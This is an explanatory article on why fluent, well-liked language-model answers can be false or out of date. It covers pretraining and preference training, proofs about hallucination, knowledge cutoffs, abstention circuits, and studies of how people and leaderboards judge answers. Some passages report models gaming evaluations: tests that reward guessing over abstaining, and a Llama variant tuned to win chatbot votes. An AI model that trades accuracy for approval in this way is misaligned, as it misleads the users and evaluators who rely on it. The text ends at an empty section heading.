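# Why fluent, well-liked AI text can be false or out of date, and why it is hard to check

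## How can a text be fluent and well liked, yet false or out of date?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece. It has learned from a very large body of existing writing which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training in answering questions. Their output, which researchers call synthetic text, is usually grammatical and pleasant to read. Some of it is wrong, and the wrong answers tend to be as well written as the right ones.

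Four properties of a text are easy to confuse. *Fluency* is how natural, grammatical and coherent it is. A text is *preferred* when people, or models that imitate people's choices, pick it over an alternative. *Factual accuracy* is how well its claims match the facts at the time the claims are about. *Timeliness* is whether what it presents as current is still true when someone reads it.

### One question, four answers

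Ruth Adeyemi became director of the Fenmark Trust, an invented charity, in 2021, and Jonas Weil succeeded her in March 2026. In October 2026, somebody asks a chatbot who runs the trust. The chatbot's training data end in January 2026.

The chatbot might answer, "Daniel Croft, a former river engineer, has led the Fenmark Trust since 2019 and has doubled its staff." This is false, because no Daniel Croft ever worked there. Or it might answer, "Ruth Adeyemi has led the Fenmark Trust since 2021 and has made it one of the region's best-known charities." That was true in January but went out of date in March. A chatbot with access to the web might find the change and answer, "Jonas Weil, since March, though I found only one notice of it." This answer is right, but it is short, a little grudging in tone, and less satisfying than the other two. A badly built system could output "Director Fenmark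 now Weil Jonas, March since is", which is true and current but not fluent.

| Answer | Fluent | Likely to please | Accurate | Current in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft, with career details | yes | yes | no, never | no |
| Adeyemi, with praise for the charity | yes | yes | yes, until March 2026 | no |
| Weil, with a caveat | yes | less | yes | yes |
| Weil, garbled | no | no | yes | yes |

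The Adeyemi answer is hard to classify because it was accurate in January but false in October. If it had said "in January 2026 the director was Ruth Adeyemi", it would have stayed true. Instead, it presented an old fact as a current one, an error with a different cause from the invention of Daniel Croft.

Some readers might prefer the Croft answer to the one that names Weil. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model offers either a confident sentence about Sydney, the country's "largest and most iconic city", or the single word "Canberra", and a rater may choose the Sydney answer. Like the Croft example, this is an illustration and doesn't show how often real raters do this.

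### What each stage of training optimises

Developers make a chat model in stages. At each stage, a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to improve a score. The model gets better at whatever that score measures.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, cuts documents into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This value is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The "right" token is the one in the document, so a newspaper report that Adeyemi leads the trust and a short story in which somebody else leads it are scored in the same way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an explainer from the company behind ChatGPT,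 notes that the statements have no "true/false" labels and that the model receives only positive examples of fluent language. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, adds that the training text includes inaccuracies and fiction, with no explicit mechanism for telling them from the truth.

Models still learn many true facts in pretraining, at least famous ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model fresh from pretraining, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly gave George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. The output continued the text but did not respond to it as a question.

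Nearly every sentence in a model's training data shows how English verbs agree with their subjects, but the appointment of a charity's director may appear in only one press release. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between national capitals, which also appear often, and the birthdays of private people, which may appear only once, in an obituary. They use this contrast to derive a lower limit on how often a pretrained model will err. A model that has not stored a person's birthday cannot work it out from a pattern, but it can still write a fluent sentence with a date that is probably wrong.

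The next stage is fine-tuning on example answers. Lambert points out that a pretrained model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because it extends the pattern of questions. To change this, developers collect prompts with good responses and run the same next-token training on them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by hired contractors, to fine-tune InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Two years later, the open model Tülu 3 was trained on about a million examples, and according to Lambert most of them were synthetic text from other models, including GPT-4o.

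At this stage, the model is scored on how closely its output resembles the example. If the person or model that wrote the example got a name wrong, training teaches the wrong name. Imitation also provides no examples of what to avoid, so a fluent falsehood that appears in no demonstration is not specifically penalized.

Preference training comes after that, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. The chat model then answered some 31,000 prompts while a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its parameters to favor answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains a newer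 method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

The number reflects which answers people picked, which makes good sense for some requests. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Nobody could write a formula for that, so a human choice is about the best signal available. "Who is the president of the United States?" has a correct answer, but comparing two responses to it yields the same sort of data. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. A labeler who compares the Croft and Adeyemi answers in October 2026 has to reward a wrong name unless the form lets her reject both.

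Preference training can take truth into account. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to consider truthfulness, but to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the signal was noisy as well as indirect. Even so, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, its starting point, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Presumably the labelers caught many of the falsehoods and marked them down, which they cannot do when they can't tell that an answer is false.

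Since late 2024, developers have added a further training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike the earlier stages, it rewards correctness directly, using an automatic check of the model's answer, but it works only for tasks that allow such a check, mainly mathematics. The question about the Fenmark Trust also has a definite answer, but a program cannot calculate it from the question alone. Finding it requires a recent source.

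### Hallucination, cutoff, abstention, calibration

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. People usually call such output a *hallucination*, meaning a plausible but false or unsupported statement from a model.

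Researchers have used "hallucination" both for output that departs from the prompt or a source the model was supposed to follow, and for output that departs from the facts. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) calls consistency with the source faithfulness and consistency with the facts factuality. A text can easily have one without the other. Suppose a 2025 article names Adeyemi as director, a summary of it names Weil, and Weil is director by October 2026. The summary is then factually correct but unfaithful to its source.

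Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. The term first described machine translations unrelated to the original text, then summaries with unsupported passages, and later any fluent content that was factually wrong. In their example, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks for his address, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries may call this reply a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering may call it correct. They propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should first specify what counts as true, what information the model was given, and which source takes priority when two conflict. Without these details, a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% has no clear meaning.

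In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024, after the Paris games, that answer was wrong. Because it agrees with the training data, they do not call it a hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it would be one if the evaluator judged it against the present-day world. The narrower usage seems more practical here because it distinguishes outdated statements from those that were never true.

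The date in that example is the model's *knowledge cutoff*, after which its training data contain little or nothing. Developers publish these dates but don't all define them the same way. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". In September 2026, the reliable knowledge cutoff was June 2026 for Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, and February 2025 for Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model still on sale.

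A model's knowledge cutoff is blurred in practice. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, for instance because the date covers only pretraining and the developer gathered preference data later. Asking the model doesn't help either. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while its developer gave January 2025. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that looks for changes in scores on dated questions, placed the latest such change at December 2024. *FinCutBench* (2026), a monthly test of financial knowledge by Li, Wan and colleagues, therefore reports two dates for each model where possible: the month when accuracy begins to fall and the month when it reaches its lower level.

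A model can *abstain*, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Any of the three chatbots could have done this when asked about PGGB. Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely its best guess is to be right, so its calibration matters. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. She may still be a poor forecaster in other ways, and a well-calibrated model may still be able to answer very few questions correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

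### Producing true text, keeping it current, checking it

These are separate problems, and fixing one can leave the others unsolved. Bang and colleagues observe that abstention prevents invented answers but adds no knowledge. If the model had abstained, it would not have named Daniel Croft, but the user would have had no name at all.

Even if developers solved the first difficulty completely, so that a model reproduced every fact in its training data correctly and invented nothing, it would still name Ruth Adeyemi in October 2026. Most developers leave a model's parameters unchanged after release, while charities keep changing directors, so more of the model's answers become outdated each month it stays in use. Its confidence in those answers could also be high, because everything in its training data supports them.

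Checking is also hard because the person who asks who runs the Fenmark Trust does not know the answer, and the Croft, Adeyemi and Weil answers all read like something a knowledgeable person might write. She needs an outside source, which may itself be out of date or synthetic. To grade a whole system, somebody has to write an answer key for many such questions and keep it up to date. Using a key from February 2026 in October would mark Adeyemi, the outdated answer, as right and Weil, the current one, as wrong.

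## Why does a model trained to predict text state things that are false?

False statements in the training text explain some of a model's errors, but not why it would invent a director whom no document named. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fitted only to true documents will still produce certain kinds of falsehood. The argument first appeared in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

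This needs a proof because some models never state anything false, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only recites documents from an error-free corpus. Both do badly at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general. A model that matched them perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem is informative about models between these extremes, which developers have trained well on a large but finite corpus.

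### Writing true text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a task that looks easier: reading a finished text and deciding whether it is valid. Half of the test items are true texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution. The other half are false texts, picked uniformly at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier here, because it assigns each text a probability. If there are |E| plausible false texts, the rule is to call a text valid when its probability exceeds 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. The theorem then links the classifier's mistakes to the model's own:

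error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false text, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The calibration term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution those texts make up.

Suppose the training data never mention Jonas Weil's birthday. Of the 365 possible statements about it, one is true and 364 are false. A model that has no information about the date gives each statement a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The floor on the model's error rate is therefore 100% − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is consistent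 with a model that picks a date at random being wrong 364 times in 365.

The factor of two comes from how the test weights its items. A false text above the threshold counts for 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. True texts below the threshold need a different argument. If δ is small, the model must place about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each true text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to false texts.

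### Why prediction training keeps the calibration term small

The bound is useful only if δ is usually small, and training should reduce δ. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to texts above the threshold, but only 60% of training documents are such texts, so δ is 0.1. If we multiply the probabilities of those texts by a factor *s* and rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the average loss changes by −0.6 log *s* + log(1 + 0.7(*s* − 1)). The slope of this expression at *s* = 1 is 0.7 − 0.6, which is δ, so lowering *s* slightly below 1 lowers the loss. Whenever δ is not zero, some simple rescaling of this kind lowers the loss, and a training procedure that lowers the loss step by step should find it.

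This condition is weak, because a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would satisfy it without having learned anything. Pretrained models also pass stricter tests. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to free-form answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models given later instruction training were not, nor were pretrained models that reasoned step by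 step before answering. They argue that training can correct a model's confidence in an answer only if the model can predict that answer before writing the first word, which is hard when it reasons at length first.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, that can estimate how often a model will face a question like the one about Weil's birthday, even though nobody can count the facts missing from a corpus. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she recorded only once, the Good–Turing estimate is a 5% chance that her next bird will belong to a new species. The reasoning is that if she removes one of her records at random, there is a 5% chance that it is the only record of its species, so that the species does not appear in the other 999.

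Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions with arbitrary answers. Their *singleton rate* is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. The crucial step in their supplement is to imagine that the answers to all unseen questions are chosen only after training ends. This changes nothing, because the training data carried no information about those answers. Any classifier then performs at chance on those questions, so twice its misclassification rate roughly equals their total probability, which the singleton rate estimates.

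With *N* training examples, the resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. For birthdays, |E| is 364, so 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. With a singleton rate of 20%, the floor depends on the amount of data as follows.

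| Training examples | Finite-sample correction | Floor on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The bound is uninformative at 100,000 examples, but this doesn't mean that the model makes few errors. The bound includes a correction so that it holds 99% of the time, and this correction is large when the sample is small.

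The popular version of the result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This leaves out that the first 20% is a share of training examples, not of people, and that the error rate weights each question by how often it appears in the training data, so Einstein's birthday counts many times. A user who asks mainly about obscure people should therefore expect an error rate much higher than the 20% minimum.

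A model's errors need not be about the facts that appear once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses at random on the rest. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound of 18.0% is close to the best a calibrated model can do. All of the algorithm's errors are about facts that never appeared in the data, and the number of facts that appear once serves only to estimate how many are missing.

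Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not eliminate false statements, and the bound already accounts for such examples. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the text, and it still guesses on the remaining unseen questions.

### Spelling, letter counts and other errors

A model that invents a birthday hardly ever misspells a word, because spelling, like grammar, follows patterns. A classifier that has learned those patterns can reject the preprint's example of an invalid text, "Greatings. How kan eye help?", without having seen it before. Models also get national capitals mostly right, but for a different reason. The singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, so the bound allows a model to get them all right.

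The main theorem covers every kind of misclassification, including errors unrelated to rare facts. Some errors occur because the model is too weak for the task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it, so they could not use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". When both are equally common, such a model is wrong at least half the time. Letter counting is a newer example. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It processes the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K, so it does not receive each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

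Academic references may belong here too. Authors repeat their papers' titles on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Models also make errors when questions differ from anything in the training text. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and may lead some models to a wrong answer. Other tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, would take an infeasible amount of computation. A pretrained model may also repeat misconceptions from its training text, though later training removes some of them.

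### How well the theory fits real models

Real corpora violate several of the theorem's assumptions. They contain errors and state the same fact in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise a model's error rate. This is plausible for the corpus errors, but the effect of varied wording is harder to judge because the proof allows only one text per fact. Someone applying it to a real corpus would have to decide whether "born on 3 May" and "turned forty on 3 May" are two mentions of one birthday or two singletons.

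Drawing the false texts uniformly at random can greatly affect the floor. One wrong birthday is as plausible as another, but some wrong names are much more plausible than others. Suppose a model has narrowed the director of the Fenmark Trust down from a million possible names to five, including the right one, and gives each a probability of 20%. It will be wrong 80% of the time. Yet as a classifier it correctly rejects nearly all of the million names, so its misclassification rate and the floor are both almost zero. If the test includes only the five serious candidates, the floor rises to 75%. The inequality is true in both cases, but how informative it is depends on which falsehoods one counts as plausible.

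The singleton bound also requires the answers to be arbitrary, so that nothing in the training data makes one unseen answer more likely than another. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under a similar assumption in an earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, a model can discover almost nothing. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. A model that writes such statements makes between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries per falsehood. If each statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per falsehood. When they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, training sets with more singletons led to more correct proposals that the models could not have seen. Writing unseen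 statements can therefore produce both falsehoods and discoveries, in a ratio that depends on the subject.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton account most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They built training sets from film records (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how often each record was repeated. They then trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before, and used them to generate new records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. However, some of the errors may have occurred because a bigram model is weak and can join halves of two true records into a false one.

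Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small transformer models, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer false statements. They then deliberately miscalibrated a model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This cut the rate of false statements by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The model became overconfident about some familiar facts and so generated them more often, without learning any new ones. This is what one would expect if calibration forces a model to guess.

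The trick does not work reliably, however. In two GPT-2 models, only early repetition reduced false statements, by 8 to 10%, while late repetition increased them. Both models are tiny by current standards. Fine-tuning on facts that are new to a model can also increase hallucination by itself.

Evidence from large models is mixed on whether they make fewer errors about things that appear often in their training data. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data, and found that models invent authors less often for highly cited papers, across models and disciplines. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) looked at the codes that a clinical vocabulary assigns to medical concepts. The correlation between a concept's frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and the rate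 of invented codes was only −0.04, so frequency explained less than 1% of the variation. This may be a poor test of the theory, because a model has to learn which code goes with which concept, and doctors write "asthma" far more often than anyone writes its code next to it. Still, the result suggests that a concept's general familiarity is a poor guide to whether a model will get a detail about it right.

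### Is hallucination inevitable?

A stronger claim than any of these is that no language model can be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a version of this in *Hallucination is Inevitable* with a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all models in some computable class as *m*₀, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to each input *s*ᵢ as something different from what the models *m*₀ to *m*ᵢ output. Model *m*₅ is therefore wrong on *s*₅ and every later input. Every other model in the list is likewise wrong from its own numbered input onward, so each one errs on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data.

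The "truth" in this proof is a function constructed to make the models fail, with exactly one correct output for every input. Questions about charities or birthdays don't obviously resemble it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but almost no user would notice. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small, even though the model still fails on infinitely many inputs. That condition is hard to meet, because even a good algorithm can't learn a birthday that no document records.

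Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge. The preprint goes further, describing a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no errors, which is consistent with the inequality because the system is badly calibrated as measured by δ. If the training text gives Weil's birthday and a model always abstains, δ is 1 and the inequality no longer sets a minimum error rate above zero. The preprint therefore holds that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. In a talk on the OpenAI work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

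A system can avoid every wrong answer by abstaining, but it then leaves questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines this tradeoff for yes-or-no questions in formal mathematics. No computable procedure can tell apart certain pairs of question sets, one where every answer is "yes" and one where every answer is "no", so no computable system can guarantee correct answers on both sets.

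Of these results, the singleton bound seems the most relevant to ordinary chatbots, because it shows which facts lead to errors. It also shows that to avoid those errors, a model has to stop imitating the training distribution when it lacks the fact. Whether it does so depends on training after pretraining, including test scores that reward guessing over abstaining.

### How a model settles on answering

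Chatbots sometimes abstain, so something inside them must favour either answering or abstaining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for it in ten instruction-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three question sets that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as those with no definite answer or those about a passage that lacks the needed information.

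Before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible next token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

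To find the parts responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) and each MLP sublayer (one that processes information at a single position). They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close them all. They classified components as promoting an answer if their gates stayed open despite pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if their gates stayed closed despite pressure to open. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of all components.

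The components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later layers, where they often failed to outweigh the earlier ones. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate wrongful answers.

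The two labels are a simplification. Removing the answer-promoting components should have made the models abstain more. Instead, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, because the margin no longer separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. The study also leaves out wrong answers to questions that have an answer, so it does not cover the invention of Daniel Croft.

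Within that scope, the models' internal signals contained more information than their behaviour reflected. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to use the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether to answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

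## Can people and AI judges tell an accurate answer from a well-written one?

A reader cannot see a model's internal signals and has only the text, perhaps with a second text to compare it with. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what people respond to when they judge texts like these. They gave four language models three kinds of task: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. One group of crowd workers marked each answer for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score.

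Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented something in the user's request lowered it much less. A developer who sees only the overall scores will therefore notice excessive refusals sooner than factual errors.

The workers also agreed least about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. A refusal is obvious, but spotting a wrong date takes knowledge or a search. Workers' general impressions of an answer also affected how they marked errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though changing the prompt does not make a statement false. They had probably decided the answers were bad and judged the facts accordingly.

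### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to each prompt. The model had to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, in simple language, or in complex language. New crowd workers marked the errors, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude refusals.

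| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors roughly twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowd workers, however, marked errors more than three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones.

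The researchers' own figures are rough because they knew what they were testing and had only 300 answers, about 60 for each of the five instructions. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore only seven or eight answers. The crowd workers' figures come from many more answers, and they are also low under every instruction, although the workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers earned £0.60 for checking two answers against the whole list of errors, which works out to less than three minutes per pair at the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour.

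Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This correlation alone does not show that people reward a confident tone, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. The crowd workers' error marks are better evidence because the researchers varied the tone themselves in that test.

### Programmers, trivia and long explanations

Programmers can test an answer by running its code, so they should be harder to fool. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked its answers line by line and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They then asked 12 programmers to compare some of these answers with ones people had written.

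The programmers failed to recognise an incorrect answer 39% of the time, even though all of them ran code from at least one answer. They often missed errors that were hard to check, such as those that required running the code in a programming environment or reading long documentation. When asked afterwards why they had believed a wrong answer, seven of the twelve said that its explanations were logical and insightful and that it was comprehensive and easy to read. ChatGPT's answers often included phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", and included warnings about side effects less often than the human answers did.

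Still, the programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more correct on average, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. When they preferred ChatGPT, 77% of the answers they chose contained errors. How poorly that reflects on their judgment depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong to begin with. The study had twelve participants and used a model from 2022, so the exact percentages matter less than the reasons people gave for their mistakes.

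Most readers can't test an answer by running it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge whether an answer is correct from the text alone. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were short-answer trivia. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

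In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the correct answer about 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained information about likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

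In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed readers answers with explanations of about 100 words, about 30 words, or none, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be chance). This is stronger evidence about length than most, because the researchers assigned the lengths and balanced them across questions. It applies to readers who had no specialist knowledge and were told not to look up the answers to the trivia questions. Many chatbot users are in much the same position when they don't check an answer.

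### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards collect such judgements on a large scale. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from game results. The method assigns each AI model a strength, and the larger the difference between two strengths, the more likely the stronger model is to win.

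In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation behind the site described how it corrects this ranking for style. If the two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the corrected version is

probability that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *γz*))

where *z* measures how much the two answers differ in some feature of style, and *γ* is the weight of that feature. The fit estimates strengths and weights together from all the votes. For length, *z* starts from the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The method then normalises these values so that the weights of different features are comparable.

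LMSYS corrected its model rankings for answer length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one unit on the normalised scale would win about 56% of votes. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

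Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended style control to emojis and emotional tone, which a language model classified from very negative to very positive. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the corrected ranking. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

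None of these corrections checks whether an answer is true. If two answers have the same length, layout and tone, and one names an invented director of the Fenmark Trust, the formula leaves the vote unchanged. The site also does not correct for assertiveness, which misled Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers. The correction may also remove too much. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so some of the weight on length may reflect quality.

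### Citations that do not support the text

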